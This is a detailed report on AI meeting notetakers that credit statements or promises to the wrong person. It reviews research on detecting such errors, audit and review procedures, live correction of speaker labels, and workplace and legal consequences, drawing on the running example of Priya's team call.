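The annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the council meetings, which is modest for professionals making a yes-or-no decision. Some had marked sentences as false that were only incomplete or off topic. The researchers removed these false alarms after reading the annotators' written explanations, without which they would have had little basis for doing so.

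Kirstein and colleagues used 35 meetings from the QMSum collection for the 2024 study of meeting errors. Four graduate students checked 175 summaries of these meetings, written by five models. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 when annotators agree completely. For one model only, they also rated how badly a wrong reference damaged a summary, and their agreement on this was 0.85.

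The models in that study included GPT-3.5 and the small open model Zephyr-7B, so its error rates are out of date, but one pattern may still hold. In those two models' summaries, wrong references were strongly associated with features of spoken language, such as false starts, repetition and filler words. Summaries by the older type of model in the study showed no such link. The association doesn't establish a cause, but it is a reason to test a notetaker on ordinary, untidy speech as well as on scripted dialogue.

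For DIAL-SUMMER, two in-house annotators checked all 192 summaries for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. About 24% of the summaries swapped speakers or misordered turns, so speaker misattribution affected at most that share. The figure for meetings could well be higher, since these chats had only two speakers, a human and an AI assistant. The generic labels "Human" and "Assistant" probably explain why no summary made assumptions about a speaker's gender or race, which the researchers had seen in summaries of chats between named people.

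### Scoring with shared words and entailment

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers use automatic scores. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, can easily be higher for a false summary than for a true one. Suppose the human summary is "Ana is cancelling the demo on Thursday." The false summary "Marcus is cancelling the demo on Thursday" shares six of its seven words and scores 86%. The correct summary "Ana has called off the demo" shares only three words and scores 46%.

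*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) compared such scores with human annotations of 170 meeting summaries. Summaries with coreference errors, where a name or pronoun refers to the wrong person or thing, tended to score slightly higher on one version of ROUGE (correlation 0.19). BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning instead of exact words, was almost uncorrelated with these errors (0.08).

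Other automatic scores can mislead too. The 2024 study of meeting errors found that perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, was better for summaries with wrong references. This makes sense because the false sentence "Marcus is cancelling the demo" is as ordinary as the true one. CONFIT's training raised people's ratings of faithfulness on the AMI meetings, but BARTScore, another model-based measure, went down.

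An *entailment check* suits the problem better because it tests whether the source supports a sentence. The software scores how well passages of the conversation support the sentence, and any sentence that scores below a chosen threshold counts as unsupported. Marcus's remark supports "Marcus said Ana might cancel the demo" but not "Marcus is cancelling the demo". The passage has to include the speaker's name, or the check can't confirm that Marcus said it.

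TofuEval compared entailment checks with language models as judges. On sentences about the main topics of the interviews, AlignScore, an entailment metric, missed 37.9% of the faulty sentences and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the sound ones. GPT-4 missed 68.8% and wrongly flagged 1.4%. A team using AlignScore would have spent much of its time checking sound sentences, while one using GPT-4 would have had fewer sentences to check but missed most of the errors.

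AlignScore and the other specialised metrics also found a larger share of misreferencing errors than GPT-4 did. Yet GPT-4's answers on the interviews were almost identical over three runs, with a kappa of 0.96, so a judge can be very consistent and still miss most of the errors. GPT-4 did better than AlignScore on the council meetings. The GPT-4 version tested was from June 2023, so these results can't be used to rank current models.

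### How well language models find misattribution

*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* also introduced MESA, an evaluator that runs on GPT-4o. It looks for one type of error at a time, because a model asked about all eight types at once confused their definitions and gave superficial reasons. For each type, it lists possible errors, rates how serious each one is, and then gives a score.

On the 170 meeting summaries, the three steps raised balanced accuracy from 85.3% to 89.0% for coreference errors and from 71.0% to 77.6% for hallucinations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The extra steps found more errors but also made the scoring too harsh, especially on subjective matters such as relevance.

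MESA can also have several models criticise a draft assessment before one of them writes the final version. Kirstein and colleagues tried this with four different models and with several copies of GPT-4o. The results were broadly similar, so they chose the copies. The 89.0% comes from the version without this discussion.

That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure exactly what Priya needs, because coreference errors only partly overlap with misattribution. The summaries also came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

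Ramnath and colleagues tested newer judges on narrower types of error. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the two strongest for whole summaries.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Neither judge did much better than guessing at detecting changed meaning, the error type that would include turning Tom's offer into a promise. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated changes that the fairly strict annotators had marked. The type is also so broad that it includes replacing mushrooms with tofu in a recipe request, so these scores don't show how well the judges would detect a false promise. The scores do give developers good reason to test for false promises separately.

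The usefulness of a judge with a balanced accuracy of about 71% for speaker misattribution depends heavily on how common the error is. If 10 summaries in every 100 credit something to the wrong speaker, a judge that flags 71% of faulty summaries and passes 71% of sound ones will flag about seven of the 10 faulty summaries and about 26 of the 90 sound ones. Only about one flag in five will be right, and the judge will miss about three faulty summaries. If both rates were 89%, nearly half the flags would be right.

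A judge can also flag the right sentence for the wrong reason, and Ramnath and colleagues did not check their judges' reasons. In a small test for TofuEval, people compared a model's explanation with the annotator's for sentences that both had marked as faulty. The explanations matched in 80% of GPT-4's 20 cases and 50% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The reason matters as much as the flag if a developer wants to fix errors automatically, because a correction based on the wrong reason can leave the error in place. For example, if a judge objects to "Marcus is cancelling the demo" because of the day, the correction won't replace Marcus with Ana.

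### Checklists with separate questions about names and certainty

Developers can also give a judge a list of yes-or-no questions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this on 146 summaries of chats and meetings from the SummEdits collection. People had labelled half of these summaries as consistent with the conversation and half as inconsistent. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a general list of 10 checks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied it.

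Several of the questions match the faults in Priya's summaries. One is whether the summary credits every statement, decision and action item to the right participant, and another is whether it turns suggestions and tentative plans into firm commitments. Others cover lost conditions, invented agreement and separate items merged into one. With separate questions, a judge is less likely to ignore names altogether, as the faithfulness judge in *OSynth* was instructed to do.

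A summary passed only if every answer was yes, so each extra question was another chance to fail. When the judge made a single decision about whether a summary was consistent, it passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones. With all 10 checks, it passed 76.7% and caught 83.6%. Even if 10 checks each wrongly fail just 5% of good summaries, independently of one another, only about 60% of good summaries will pass all of them (0.95^10).

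The researchers then showed 46 of the labelled summaries, with the judge's answers, to Opus, which rewrote the checklist to match the human decisions more closely. They tested the new list of 11 checks on the other 100 summaries, 51 of which were consistent. It passed 78.4% of the consistent summaries, compared with 72.5% for the original list.

Opus then reviewed the improved checklist for gaps and ambiguity, without seeing any labels and free to change anything. After the first review, the number of consistent summaries that passed fell from 40 of 51 (78.4%) to 28 (54.9%). After a second review, it rose to 30 (58.8%). The checklist then caught 42 of the 49 inconsistent summaries, two more than before the reviews, but passed 10 fewer consistent ones.

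The three checks that the first review added look sensible for meetings. One covers decisions that people later changed, another covers misleading omissions, and the third covers jokes, hypotheticals and reported speech. They could catch a withdrawn promise, an omitted condition and Marcus's second-hand news about Ana. But the review also removed allowances for loose phrasing and reasonable interpretation that were derived from the human labels, so the pass rates can't show how much each change contributed.

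Some of the lost passes might be acceptable to a company that wants a stricter standard for promises than the SummEdits labellers used. The company should set that standard with its own labelled examples rather than leave a model to tighten the checklist by itself. Asgari and colleagues also tried restricting Opus to deleting or merging checks, but the pass rate still fell, to 70.6%, because the merged checks were longer.

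They suggest looking at what each check contributes before changing it. If two checks fail the same faulty summary, each gets half the credit, and if only one does, it gets all the credit. If only the check on attribution fails the summary "Marcus is cancelling the demo", deleting that check would let the summary pass, even if the check seemed vague or redundant to a model reviewing the list. In another part of the study, which graded security reports, models deleted 186 checks while reviewing their lists, and 78 of those had caught a faulty report that no other check caught.

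A checklist can be too strict and still have high overall accuracy. One list for the security reports passed only 5.6% of the correct reports and caught 98.6% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed. Developers often build test sets by planting errors, so they should separately report the share of good summaries passed and the share of faulty ones caught.

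The inconsistent summaries in SummEdits are edited versions of correct ones, such as one in which "butter" became "ghee". A judge may find these edits easier or harder to detect than errors a notetaker makes by itself. The study also used only Claude models as judges. Each summary was labelled only as consistent or inconsistent, so the results can't be used to calculate a detection rate for misattribution alone.

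### Auditing a notetaker in use

None of these benchmarks tests a finished product from recording to summary, so a company that wants to know how often its notetaker misreports people has to check some of its own meetings. It can do this with a fairly simple procedure.

1. Choose meetings at random from a fixed period, such as the past month. Picking the ones people complained about would exaggerate the error rate. If some calls have several people sharing a microphone, sample those separately.
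2. Copy out every claim about a person from each summary and task list. This includes what someone said, wanted, decided, agreed to, did or promised, and every assignee. Split a sentence that makes several claims.
3. Find each claim in the recording and listen to enough of the conversation to understand it. For a promise, check the rest of the meeting for a withdrawal. For an email summary, open the original messages instead.
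4. Mark each claim as supported, wrong or impossible to settle. For a wrong claim, note whether the fault is the person, the strength or merged context, and allow more than one. Note too whether the transcript already had the wrong speaker label.
5. Have a second person check some of the summaries without seeing the first person's marks. Both should write a short reason for each error, so that they can tell a real disagreement from a misread instruction.
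6. Report the share of claims that were wrong and the share of summaries with at least one wrong claim.

The summary of Priya's call contains three claims about people: that Tom will do the migration next week, that Lena agreed, and that Marcus is cancelling the demo. All three are wrong, but they count as one faulty summary.

Auditors need the recording because they can't reliably find wrong speaker labels from the transcript alone. If the product deletes recordings automatically, the company has to arrange to keep the sampled ones before the audit starts, with the participants' knowledge. cpWER can measure the transcript separately, but someone must first prepare a correct transcript, which takes much longer than checking a few claims.

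This procedure can miss omissions because it starts from what the summary contains. If the summary leaves out Lena's objection and never mentions her, the auditor has no claim to check. For a few meetings, the auditor should first listen to the whole recording and list the promises, decisions and objections, then look for them in the summary. The auditor should count these omissions separately.

Checking summaries takes time. TofuEval's annotators needed an average of 36 minutes to judge the accuracy and relevance of a set of short summaries on one topic, even though the conversations had no more than about 1,200 words. An hour-long meeting contains far more speech, so a small team may manage only 20 summaries.

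### How much 20 summaries can show

Suppose an audit of 20 summaries finds 240 claims about people, and nine of them, spread over six summaries, are wrong. Then 3.75% of the claims are wrong, and 30% of the summaries contain at least one error. A vendor would prefer the first figure, but someone deciding whether to rely on a whole summary needs the second.

Six faulty summaries in 20 is a small count, and another 20 meetings might easily have produced four or nine. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate, using a method that would include it in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson method works reasonably well for small samples:

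(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here *p* is 0.3, the share of faulty summaries; *n* is 20, the number of summaries; and *z* is 1.96, for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.396 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or about 15% to 52%, so the notetaker might make a mistake about a person in anywhere from one in seven summaries to half of them.

With 60 faulty summaries in 200, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. The formula shouldn't be applied in the same way to the 240 claims, because claims from one meeting aren't independent. If the software puts Lena's name on Marcus's voice, that one mistake can make five claims false. Counting them as five independent errors would make the result look more precise than it is.

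Small audits are also unreliable for comparing products. If a second notetaker made errors in three of 20 summaries, its rate would be 15%, half that of the first, but its interval would run from 5% to 36%. Testing both products on the same meetings would make the comparison fairer, though 20 meetings could still be too few to show a difference. If an audit of 20 summaries found no errors, the interval would still extend to 16%.

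## Checking and correcting a summary before people act on it

Somebody has to check a summary before it goes out. An audit of past meetings can show how often a notetaker misreports people, but it won't stop a new false summary from reaching someone's task list. Checking every line takes a long time, so the reviewer should start with the claims that could do the most harm.

### An order for the review

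1. Pick out the claims that bind or blame a named person, such as promises, approvals, refusals and cancellations.
2. Open the passage behind each claim and read enough around it to see what the speaker was answering.
3. Listen to the recording if the speaker label is doubtful, for example because the remark is very short, people were talking over each other or several of them shared a microphone.
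4. Restore any condition or hedge that the summary dropped, and name anyone who was only passing on news.
5. Ask the people named whether the summary reports their tasks and decisions correctly.
6. Send it.

Someone who starts checking from the summary can miss what it leaves out. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, describes omissions as hard to spot. Before opening the summary, the organiser can spend a minute writing down the promises and objections she remembers.

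In the constructed example, Priya reviews both summaries after Tom forwards Ana's email. The call summary reads, "Tom will do the migration next week with Lena's agreement; Marcus is cancelling the demo." The email summary reads, "Tom cancelled Thursday's demo." All four claims assign someone a commitment or blame, so she checks each one.

The first claim comes from Tom's remark "I could look at the migration next week, if Lena's happy with that", which is an offer. Suppose the transcript attributes the next remark, "I'd rather wait for legal", to Marcus. The remark is short and comes straight after Tom mentions Lena, so Priya plays the recording and hears Lena's voice. Lena did not agree to anything. Marcus's own remark shows he was repeating what Ana had told him, and the header copied into Tom's forwarded email shows Ana wrote the cancellation.

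Priya asks Tom and Lena whether she has understood them correctly. They confirm it, and she sends this:

> Tom offered to look at the migration next week if Lena agrees. Lena would rather wait for legal. Nobody has taken on the migration, and whether it should wait for legal is still an open question. Ana has cancelled Thursday's demo, according to an email that Tom forwarded. There are no action items.

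She leaves out Marcus's remark because Ana's email has overtaken it.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Most summaries are longer than Priya's. Suppose the summary of an hour-long call contains 12 claims about people, four of which commit someone to something or blame them. Priya reads and edits the summary in two minutes, then spends one minute checking the transcript passage behind each of those four claims. She spends two minutes listening to the recording to check one doubtful speaker label, and a minute writing to each of two people. The review takes 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 minutes. If she would otherwise have spent 15 minutes writing up the meeting herself, she still saves five minutes.

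Checking all 12 claims against both the transcript and the recording, at three minutes each, would take 36 minutes, plus the two for reading and editing. That is 23 minutes more than writing the notes herself. She could check at most four claims and still save time by using the summary.

That calculation ignores the time an error would waste. If a wrongly recorded promise would take an hour to sort out, a three-minute check that reliably caught it would be worth making whenever the chance of an error exceeded 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If the wrong name on a passing remark would waste only five minutes, the chance would have to exceed 60%. The review therefore begins with promises and cancellations. A full check can still make sense if many absent colleagues will rely on the summary, since one person's work benefits them all.

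Real review times vary enormously. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Some staff spent minutes checking the notes and others spent hours, reports the institute's Imogen Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*

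People may also misjudge how much time they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but the measured savings were inconsistent. A team that wants to know whether its notetaker saves time should count the time spent checking and correcting summaries.

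### Whether people open links and notice errors

Many products link each summary point to its source to make checking quicker, but people often ignore these links. *MeetMap* (2025) describes one example, Otter.ai, where clicking on a summary point opens the matching part of the transcript.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to answer general questions using nine AI systems and to judge whether the systems' answers were accurate. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that in everyday web searches, people clicked on a cited source in just 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI Overviews.

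People may click more often in meeting summaries than these rates suggest, because a manager checking her own team's promises has more reason to click than someone looking up why leaves change colour. Habit also affects whether people check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment with six questions in which 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI's own links for every question and 63 never did. A company that leaves checking to individual employees will therefore find that it is done very unevenly.

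Showing the evidence beside the claim may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources shown on the same page, for instance under a dropdown button, than with links to other sites. For an action item, that would mean putting Tom's exact words directly under the task.

Polished notes may also make people less prepared to check them. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), participants rated the quality of fully automated notes at 5.20 on average, compared with 4.20 for a version that supplied only a transcript, though these ratings measure how good the notes seemed rather than how accurate they were. Participants were also less keen to take their own notes with the automated version (2.63 against 3.80), and people without their own notes have less to compare a summary with.

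People who want to check an AI's work can still miss its errors. *Semantic Commit* (2025) tested software that looks for conflicts in the instructions people store for an AI system. Eight participants said they would not trust an AI to make changes without checking them, yet participants sometimes relied too heavily on the tools. The paper warns that users may miss a conflict because the software didn't flag it. Similarly, a notetaker that highlighted doubtful names could lead readers to trust the names it didn't highlight.

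Careful review can remove most errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer's experience may matter. In an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital discharge notes, one described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in, according to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*.

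That is only one error, and none of these studies measured how many colleagues notice a wrong name planted in a meeting summary. A mention of a splint that the patient isn't wearing is probably easier to notice than a promise attributed to the wrong colleague.

### What seven people did with their own meeting recaps

The study by Asthana and colleagues, a 2023 preprint published in 2025, is closer to Priya's situation. Seven Microsoft employees each brought the transcript of a recent meeting to a 90-minute interview. They used the system's two views, highlights and chapters, and talked through what they would share, correct or delete.

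In the highlights view, a "show context" option revealed up to three utterances before and after the one a note was based on. Two participants used it, and three others asked for the full transcript or a link to the video. One person opened the context of a task about submitting a paper but still couldn't see how the group had reached its decision.

The option worked for another participant, who understood a puzzling note after seeing the surrounding lines and remembering that a fault in Teams had hidden the slides. The participant suspected that the system had confused two parts of the conversation, which would be a case of merged context. A colleague who had missed the meeting might not have worked that out from the same lines.

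The chapters view gave access to the whole transcript, and five participants used it to follow discussions, see who had said what and find important tasks. A link that opens the full transcript at the right line therefore seems better for checking a promise than a short extract. An extract also wouldn't show if the speaker withdrew the promise twenty minutes later.

Four of the seven saw summaries that used the wrong pronoun with their names. One called this minor, while others felt uncomfortable. The error was more common with non-Western names. A wrong pronoun can also cause misattribution. If Priya told Tom that she would send the figures, but the summary reads "Priya told Tom that he would send the figures", it assigns her commitment to him.

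People's corrections can introduce errors too. Six participants were comfortable adding or editing notes even when they were unsure or didn't remember the meeting clearly. They were more cautious about deleting notes, partly because the prototype couldn't restore them. One participant worried about removing something that mattered to a colleague. Another would correct a good summary but would probably stop using a tool if fixing its notes took longer than writing new ones.

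The study had seven participants, all employees of one company and most of them in research meetings, so it can't show how common these reactions are. The prototype also used small models that are now old. But unlike the students checking facts for Ouyang and Narechania, the participants knew what had happened in the meetings, and several still needed more than a short extract to understand a note.

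### Correcting speaker labels during the meeting

People best remember who said what while the meeting is still going on. *Interactive Real-Time Speaker Diarization Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets participants correct speaker labels during the meeting.

The system transcribes each stretch of speech and labels it with the name of the person whose stored voice sample matches it best. Speech recognition sometimes puts two people's words in one stretch, so the system also compares short windows of sound and splits the stretch if the voice seems to change. In the current version, after every 10 utterances, a language model displays a short summary of what each person said. A participant who sees a mistake can say something like, "Hey Spark, it was Lena who wanted to wait for legal." The model then finds the sentence about waiting for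 legal and relabels it as Lena's. The system also saves the audio of that sentence as another sample of Lena's voice, which helps it recognise her later.

The researchers tested this on 16 recorded meetings from the AMI collection. In the September 2025 version, the speaker error, which is the share of speaking time labeled with the wrong speaker's name, fell from 15.34% to 8.56%. In the 2026 version, it fell from 22.05% to 10.43%, and the overall diarization error rate fell from 36.32% to 24.70%. The 2026 figures exclude overlapping speech, where labels are especially likely to be wrong.

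Most of the improvement came from splitting stretches of speech that mixed speakers and from saving new voice samples, rather than from relabelling sentences. Splitting reduced the speaker error to 17.33% before anyone made corrections. Adding corrections without saving the new voice samples raised it slightly to 17.67%. Saving the samples without changing the corrected sentences lowered it to 12.55%, and doing both lowered it to 10.43%.

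Individual corrections can still be valuable. Moving "I'd rather wait for legal" from Marcus to Lena changes the speaker label on only a couple of seconds of a recording, but it can keep the summary from reporting an agreement that never happened. Speaker error doesn't capture that benefit because it measures only how much time is attributed to the wrong speaker.

A language model also played the part of the participants. It had the correct transcript, so it could find mistakes more reliably than people who are busy talking. It made a correction about every 104.5 seconds. In a small trial with three of the researchers, the median spoken correction took 18.5 seconds. If people corrected as often as the model and took 18.5 seconds each time, they would spend about 18% of the meeting making corrections.

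The three researchers made far fewer corrections, 13 in 51 minutes, and spent 7.8% of the time on them. The prototype detected nine of the 13. It often failed to recognise non-English names, which makes it harder for people with those names to have misattributed statements reassigned to them.

A correction can also change too much. The researchers used eight other meetings to refine the model's instructions, and in one of them the software had merged several people's words into one stretch. The simulated user pointed out that a different person had asked about the cost of embossing a logo, and an early version attributed the whole stretch to that person, including someone else's "yeah that's a good idea". The researchers then told the model to reassign only the words that the correction mentioned. Errors can also start in the summary, as He and colleagues describe, and the transcript may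 already have the right label. A participant who sees only the summary can't tell where the error started, and "correcting" an accurate transcript would make it wrong.

### Having a model find and repair the errors

A company might prefer to have software do the checking. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, tested an early version of this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 meeting summaries, 31 of them free of errors. A separate copy of the model looked for each of nine types of error and explained its reasoning. Another copy then rewrote the faulty summaries using those explanations.

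Misattributed statements were counted as "coreference" errors, along with unclear references and missing names. The model was right about whether a summary had this fault 91.5% of the time. But only 19% of the summaries had it, so a checker that never reported the fault would have scored 81%. When one copy of the model had to look for all nine types of error and explain its answers, it scored 63%. For hallucinations, even the separate checker scored only 72%.

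The rewritten summaries ranked better overall, averaging 3.75 compared with 6.75 for the originals and 4.04 for summaries written by people (lower is better). GPT-4 did the ranking, although the researchers checked a sample against human judgements. The separate quality scores measured relevance, informativeness, conciseness and coherence, not how many wrong names the repair removed.

Repair also added errors. When the rewriting model received both an explanation and a suggested correction, the two sometimes contradicted each other, which could add false information to the summary. In a smaller test of up to 10 rounds of repair, later rounds sometimes improved the summary but could also make it much worse, with more repetition and hallucination. Kirstein and colleagues don't report how many new errors an average repair added. Current models may well do better, but a reviewer should still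 check the rewritten claims about people against the source.

A model can't reliably detect a wrong speaker label from the transcript alone, because a summary that repeats the label matches the text. Using a better model, or a second one to check the first, doesn't solve this. If "I'd rather wait for legal" appears under Marcus's name, a model might infer from Tom's previous remark that Lena said it and flag the line for someone to check, but only the recording can confirm who spoke.

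An automatic check can undo a valid correction. If Priya changes the summary to "Lena would rather wait for legal" but leaves the statement under Marcus's name in the transcript, the software may flag her correction as an error and change it back. She needs to correct the speaker label in the transcript too.

### The organiser or the person named

Priya can review the whole summary, so she can see if it has combined Tom's offer with Lena's objection or left out an important decision. But her memory of the call, and perhaps her hopes for it, may affect her judgment. If she wanted the migration done next week, "Tom will do the migration" may look right to her.

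Tom is a better judge of his own offer, but he may not notice errors in anyone else's items. If the list assigns Marcus a task that Lena promised to do, asking each assignee lets Marcus say the task isn't his, but nobody will ask Lena about it. People can also remember their promises as weaker than they were.

Neither Asthana and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared the two kinds of review. One participant in the recap study suggested naming people in the notes and notifying them by email, which would at least give them a chance to object. Since the two reviewers miss different things, it makes sense for the organiser to check the summary first and then ask only the people who could be held to it or blamed because of it. That keeps the number of messages small, and someone like Tom gets a question about a specific sentence instead of a request to approve two pages.

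If Priya and Tom disagree, the recording can show what he said but not whether he is willing to do the work now. The summary can record both: "Tom offered to look at the migration if Lena agreed. He has since said that he has no time next week."

### Correcting the copies

This order works only if the notetaker doesn't send the summary until the review is done. Many notetakers send it as soon as the call ends, and people pass it on. Five of the seven participants in the recap study found it easy to paste parts of a discussion into an email or workplace chat. If Priya corrects the original an hour later, the copies people have already shared won't change.

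| Where the false line may be | What Priya needs to do |
|---|---|
| Emails and chats | Send the correction to everyone who received the first version |
| The task tracker | Remove Tom's task and tell him that she has done so |
| The notetaker's stored files | Correct the transcript as well as the summary |
| Summaries of later meetings | Search for the migration and correct any line that repeats the error |

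The correction should make sense on its own. "Tom has not agreed to do the migration; he offered to look at it if Lena agrees" works better than "Please ignore point 2", because a colleague or an AI assistant may later find the correction without the first message. If her company's retention rules require Priya to keep the first version, she should mark it as superseded.

Replies make the problem worse by quoting the error. If Marcus and Ana answer the first email and their mail programs quote it, the thread contains three copies of the false line "Tom will do the migration" and perhaps one correction. An assistant that summarises the thread could repeat the false line, and the copies would appear to support it if someone checked the summary against the emails. The same can happen with a notetaker that uses its old summaries as background for new meetings.

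Sending a link to one shared summary avoids some of this, because people who open it later will see the corrected text. It won't help anyone who has already read the first version or received it as a notification. The simplest protection is to hold back the email and the task list until someone has checked the claims that commit people to something or blame them. For Priya's call, that means people read about Tom's task a few minutes later.

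## Consequences at work when a summary is wrong

If Priya sends the call summary without checking it, Tom's task list will include a migration he never promised to do. When he hasn't started by the following Friday, she may ask him why, and he may not know what she is talking about. They could sort this out in five minutes, but it would take much longer if Priya's manager had already read the summary and told a client that the migration was under way.

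Mix-ups like this seldom become public because employers have little reason to publish their own cases, though people do complain about false summaries on support forums and to advice columnists. In *AI for Meeting Transcription?*, Van Horn (2025) quotes a general warning that Alison Green, who writes the workplace advice column Ask a Manager, gave a reader about AI tools that invent whole sections of a conversation or get the nuance so wrong that the meaning changes.

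### Tasks and agreements that nobody made

On Zoom's customer forum, a user named roasterboy complained that Zoom's assistant assigned tasks to people who weren't at the meeting. A Zoom employee replied with a suggestion to search the transcript for the person's name, or to ask the AI more about the task and its owner. Searching the transcript is a good idea, but asking the AI is riskier because an assistant that has invented a task may also invent details about it.

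In October 2024, another customer complained that every summary included the same paragraph, in which the team agreed on a more structured process with clear roles for everyone and committed to meet again to review progress. According to the post, *Every summary I get has a paragraph about something* (2024), none of this was part of the meeting. A manager who missed the call could easily believe such a bland paragraph and might ask the team a month later how the new roles were working out.

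Each post comes from a single user, and nobody has independently confirmed either one. They are evidence that false records occur, but not that anyone was harmed by one.

### An objection that disappears

The phrase "with Lena's agreement" could do more damage than Tom's invented task. If the team starts the migration and legal then finds a problem, the written record will list Lena as having approved it. She would have to prove, perhaps weeks later and to people who weren't on the call, that she had objected.

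A summary can also leave out her objection. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, a post on the blog Boorghani, argues that omission is the main fault of these tools. It cites the 2024 study of 35 meetings in which Kirstein and colleagues found that 97% of one model's summaries lacked some information. The model is old, and the figure counts every kind of missing information. Lost objections must therefore have been rarer.

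Well-documented workplace cases of an AI summary omitting someone's objection are hard to find. This is weak evidence that such omissions are rare, because the person who objected may never read the summary, and her colleagues may remember only that the plan went ahead.

### False statements in official records

The strongest evidence of harmful errors comes from British social work, where AI-generated notes can influence decisions about someone's care. The charity CARE (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Ada Lovelace Institute found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools in social care. In some cases, false warnings of suicidal thoughts have reached official records. A social worker who takes over the case could believe the person had expressed such thoughts, and the person may not know the warning is there.

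The institute's research relied on interviews, which can establish that staff have come across such errors but not how often they occur. An invented warning also differs slightly from attributing one colleague's words to another, but the result is much the same for the person in the file, because the record contains a statement she never made.

Social workers take full responsibility for their use of these tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are, according to the institute's report, as quoted by the Probation Institute. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that they take this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance. Holding users responsible is reasonable only if they have the time and source material to check the notes.

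A manager might judge an employee on a false summary without making a formal record. If she reads several times that he cancelled things at short notice, she may start to think he is unreliable. Neither of them would necessarily trace her opinion back to the notetaker, so these errors could be fairly common and still produce almost no documented cases.

### A wrong promise to a client

Carrier Management (2025) reports the closest documented case to a false promise. A user named Flynn asked an AI tool, still in its pilot stage, to compile her organisation's work in various states. The tool did not distinguish funding proposals from completed work. Flynn knew the organisation well enough to recognise the errors, and she advises newer staff to ask their coworkers whether the results look accurate.

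This is a named person's account of her own experience, so it is better evidence than an anonymous post. But the tool was compiling information about projects, not summarising a call, and she caught the mistake. Sending the list to a funder would have meant claiming credit for work that nobody had done.

A false meeting summary could mislead a client. Suppose Marcus tells a client, "We could probably have it ready by June", and the notetaker emails everyone, "Marcus confirmed delivery by June." The client now has the stronger version in writing. Marcus can correct the summary the same day without much embarrassment. If he doesn't read it until May, the client may have planned around the date, and his correction will look like an attempt to back out.

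### Accurate recordings that nobody wanted

Most of the 2026 press coverage of notetakers is about accurate recordings made without people's knowledge or against their wishes, rather than about wrong summaries. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes assistants that stay on a call after some people have left, record the others gossiping about them, and email the transcript to the whole team. Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis who advises companies on these incidents, says they create some of the most excruciating problems.

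In *Waninger v. Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services*, the plaintiff sued for gender discrimination under New Jersey law over a meeting transcript that continued after she had left. She says that her managers had just dismissed her, three months into the job, and that the notetaker then recorded one of them saying he hoped to hire "a relatively strapping young man". Legal 500 notes that the allegations remain unproven.

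Nothing in that account suggests the transcript was false. The case shows how a notetaker's record can reach a court and how much its speaker labels can matter. If the software confused two managers' voices, it could attribute a discriminatory remark to the wrong one.

A company can also lose *legal privilege*, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, through unwanted recording. In *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company's* (Angelo, 2026), Arielle Patrick, who advises companies on communications, said she had often seen clients lose privilege because a notetaker sent out notes of a confidential meeting. She mentioned inaccurate notes only briefly. Amy Dufrane, who heads the human resources training and certification body HRCI, told AP that companies shouldn't use notetakers at all. The AP report is mainly about where the data goes, with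 little about false attributions.

### AI notes in American courts

No published legal decision appears to have depended on an AI summary that attributed to someone a statement or promise they didn't make. One may have been overlooked, particularly in a British or Australian tribunal, and cases that settle usually leave no judgment.

The closest case is *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, which a federal court in California ruled on in April 2026. Camarillo, a hotel franchisee, said that G6 had disobeyed a temporary restraining order, which required it, among other things, to pass on money from online bookings. The court told both sides to meet and narrow their differences. They met on Microsoft Teams, and Camarillo later filed Otter.ai transcripts that it said contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer replied that the tool had recorded him without his consent, according to Lathrop GPM's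 *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*.

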